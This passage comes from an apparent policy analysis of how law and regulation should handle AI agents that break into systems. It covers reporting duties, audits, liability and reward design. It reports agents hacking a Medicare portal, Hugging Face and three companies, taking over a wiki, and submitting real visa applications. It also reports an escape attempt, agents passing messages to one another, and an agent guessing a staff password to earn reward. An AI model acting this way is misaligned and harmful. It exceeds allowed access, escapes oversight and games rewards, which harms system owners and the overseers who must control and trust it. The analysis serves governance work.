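| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not, because the harm was too small |
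| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Almost certainly not, because they use essentially the same definition |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful, even if it happened in Europe |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | Probably |

California's law covers deaths and injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model or its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls is covered only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials said the law didn't require OpenAI to report even the breach of Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy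 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

The European rules are less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta explain that the law's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

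These laws also require companies to report to the authorities, who may not be the people in danger. A report to California's emergency services office would not have fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal in Canberra. A useful law would require a company to warn the owner of the affected system as well.

Where no law applies, companies decide what to disclose. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

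In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, largely as a research question to discuss in publications. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company has since promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI can change or abandon its own framework, which it could not do with a law. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that whether to report was currently their own decision.

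### Near misses and candid reports

A broader definition of an incident already exists. In October, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers any case in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the controls its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An event doesn't count if the main cause is an outsider's hidden command.

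Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody processed them, and the department said its systems were never compromised, so a law triggered by serious harm would not cover the incident.

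The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but didn't become one. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses and anything models do during training, testing or internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report its agent's failed attempt to break out on 8 May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. A regulator could then have asked whether an agent could get out through the package service.

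However, a developer may do a billion training and test runs. If one in a million produced a near miss, the developer would have to send the government 1,000 reports, more than most regulators could investigate. Regulators could instead ask for immediate reports of successful escapes and regular summaries of near misses, grouped by the control that failed.

A candid report that describes which safeguard failed, and when engineers knew, helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but it also helps anyone who wants to sue the company. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early. This protection should prevent the report from being used as evidence against the company, but it should not extend to the underlying facts. If it did, a company could escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it promptly.

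Australia is considering both a reporting duty and protections for developers who report. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another that suggests protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Albanese says the duty will be part of a law he plans to introduce in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that, for now, the recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

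### Audits and the people who carry them out

A report depends on what the company notices and chooses to write down, but an auditor can check whether the company would notice problems in the first place. Illinois' SB 315 is more demanding than a law that relies on reports alone because it also requires independent audits.

What the auditor examines matters a great deal, because a random sample of transcripts can easily miss rare break-ins. Suppose one test run in a million contains an unauthorised break-in. An auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its own records, using around 7,000 specialised chips, which is far more than an outside auditor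 could afford.

An auditor could learn more by testing the company's monitoring. For example, the auditor could secretly stage 100 harmless escapes and record how many set off an alarm, how long staff took to respond and whether anyone stopped the run. In June OpenAI's staff saw the warning but let the test continue, so an audit that checked only the alarm would have missed the more serious fault.

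Audits can become formalities when a company chooses and pays its auditor and decides what the auditor may see. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was independent, but OpenAI set the period that METR could examine. GovAI therefore wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which data developers must preserve.

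There are also few rules about who may call themselves an AI auditor. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct to the state. A register makes it easier to exclude an auditor who approves everything, but it doesn't show that the listed auditors can find a flaw in a test environment. Australia's plans have a similar gap. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks, "Where are those people in the plan?"

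*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including independent checks of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and internal use, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful where audits are weak. OpenAI's employees, for example, knew about the wiki long before any outsider could have asked about it.

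### The White House accord and the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord covers more of the industry than one state's law, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it mainly risks damage to its reputation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened a probe of AI developers. Unlike an invited investigator, it can compel companies to hand over documents. The probe doesn't create any new safety duties, but the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which may include advertising safeguards that a company doesn't have. Public promises such as the accord could therefore gain some legal force.

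The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually seeks a binding order instead, and can ask for penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC would also find it harder to act against a company that had made no promises, or one whose unreleased model harmed a government website instead of a customer.

### Who pays when an agent breaks in

Computer-misuse laws focus on people who break in deliberately, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. Fischer and Presta go a little too far in concluding that nobody can identify a clear responsible party when AI systems act by themselves. In the Medicare case, the party is easy to identify because OpenAI built the model, ran it and gave it the task. It is harder to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

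The law in Australia is also uncertain. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. The federal police have said only that they received no formal report of a crime and began no investigation. No court has therefore had to decide whether a company can commit this crime through an agent.

A victim doesn't have to prove intent in a negligence claim, but generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm it could have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that its first accidental break-in was hard to predict. A company would find that argument much harder to make after more than 100 notifications to affected organisations.

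The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle, because many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. An agency that spends a week checking its logs may have lost only staff time. Courts also often reduce compensation when the victim was careless, so a victim with poor security may receive less. If an intrusion cost $1 million and the court blamed the victim for 20% of it, the developer would pay $800,000.

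Several companies may share the blame. When Gemini hacked three companies, Google had supplied the model but an outside laboratory was running the test. If the laboratory had promised to keep the model offline and failed, it should probably bear more of the cost. A law could let the victims claim the full amount from either Google or the laboratory, and leave those two to divide the bill.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm its agent causes even if the developer had been careful. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which may be hard because they can't see inside an AI company. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. It prevents an average of $4 million in damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if victims can trace only one break-in in four to the developer, the safeguard saves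 the developer at most $1 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

If better reporting let victims trace three break-ins in four, the safeguard would save the developer $3 million under strict liability. If victims also had to prove negligence and succeeded only half the time, it would save $1.5 million, again too little. How well liability works therefore depends heavily on reporting. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

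The EU has extended strict liability to software, including AI, for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation, and the rules exclude damage to property used solely for professional purposes. They would be little help to a company like Hugging Face, especially against a model that its developer had never sold.

Australia's review proposes to close the gap in criminal law with a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate instead of proving an intent to break in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery.

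The law would need to define "reasonable steps" clearly. When a company runs a test on its own computers, these might include checking the network settings and stopping the run after an alarm. They are harder to define for a developer that publishes a model's files, because a criminal can download the files and remove the safeguards. A broad offence could discourage such developers from publishing useful models, but a narrow one might not require them to do anything.

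The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also make employees less willing to write down a warning, so protection for early reports would be more important under such a law.

### Changing what training rewards

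Rules about reports and damages leave companies to work out how to make their agents behave better. A company could, for example, stop rewarding an agent for getting around obstacles and give it some credit for honestly reporting that it could not finish a task.

The train-fare agent described earlier succeeds 30% of the time by searching honestly and 95% of the time by guessing a staff password. If a monitor catches half the guesses and cancels their rewards, guessing still earns a reward in 47.5% of attempts, more than honest searching does. If the developer also gives half a reward for an accurate report of failure, the honest agent earns an average of 0.65 rewards per attempt, more than the 0.475 for guessing, even though the monitor is no more accurate. The agent also still has a reason to search, because giving up immediately earns only 0.5.

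Real tasks are harder to grade because the developer has to tell an accurate report of failure from one by an agent that gave up too easily. The new habit also has to carry over from tasks involving train fares to tasks involving medical statistics.

The companies don't claim to have solved this. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", but that figure doesn't measure results. According to Anews, the safeguards OpenAI said it had strengthened after the Australian incidents included network restrictions and monitoring, which contain a badly behaved model without changing the model itself. Anthropic also calls its training insufficient for agents that browse the web.

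### Outside evaluators and a slower pace

In a September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and that the industry slow down. An embedded evaluator works inside the company day to day, so the company has less chance to choose afterwards which weeks an outsider can examine. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have seen agents leaving messages for one another and asked why the tests were continuing.

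But OpenAI's own staff saw those messages, and two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. Adding an evaluator would have made little difference if the executives could ignore its warnings too. The evaluator would need the right to take serious concerns to a regulator and to publish its findings without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Someone other than the company should also choose the evaluator, who might otherwise hold back criticism for fear of losing the job.

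A slower pace of development would relieve the pressure to put release dates ahead of such warnings. If every leading company delayed its next model by three months, each could spend the time checking training exercises and network connections without falling behind the others.

A company that delays alone may lose customers, so each company has a reason to wait for the rest. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break competition law unless a government approved it. And companies outside the agreement would catch up. If the leaders halved their speed while a rival four months behind continued at full speed, the rival would gain half a month every month and catch up after eight months. It might take longer if the rival depends on copying the leaders' work, but a long slowdown would still need the rival's cooperation or some way to verify and enforce the limit.

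National rules on reporting, audits and liability also have limited reach. They work best on companies with a known address and assets to lose, and do little against a hacker running a downloaded model or a developer in a country that won't cooperate. Even willing governments may hesitate to impose strict rules because they want AI companies to invest. Australia is encouraging developers to train models there, partly because it believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence". A regulator could use that access if the government was willing to lose some of the investment when a company refused an inspection.
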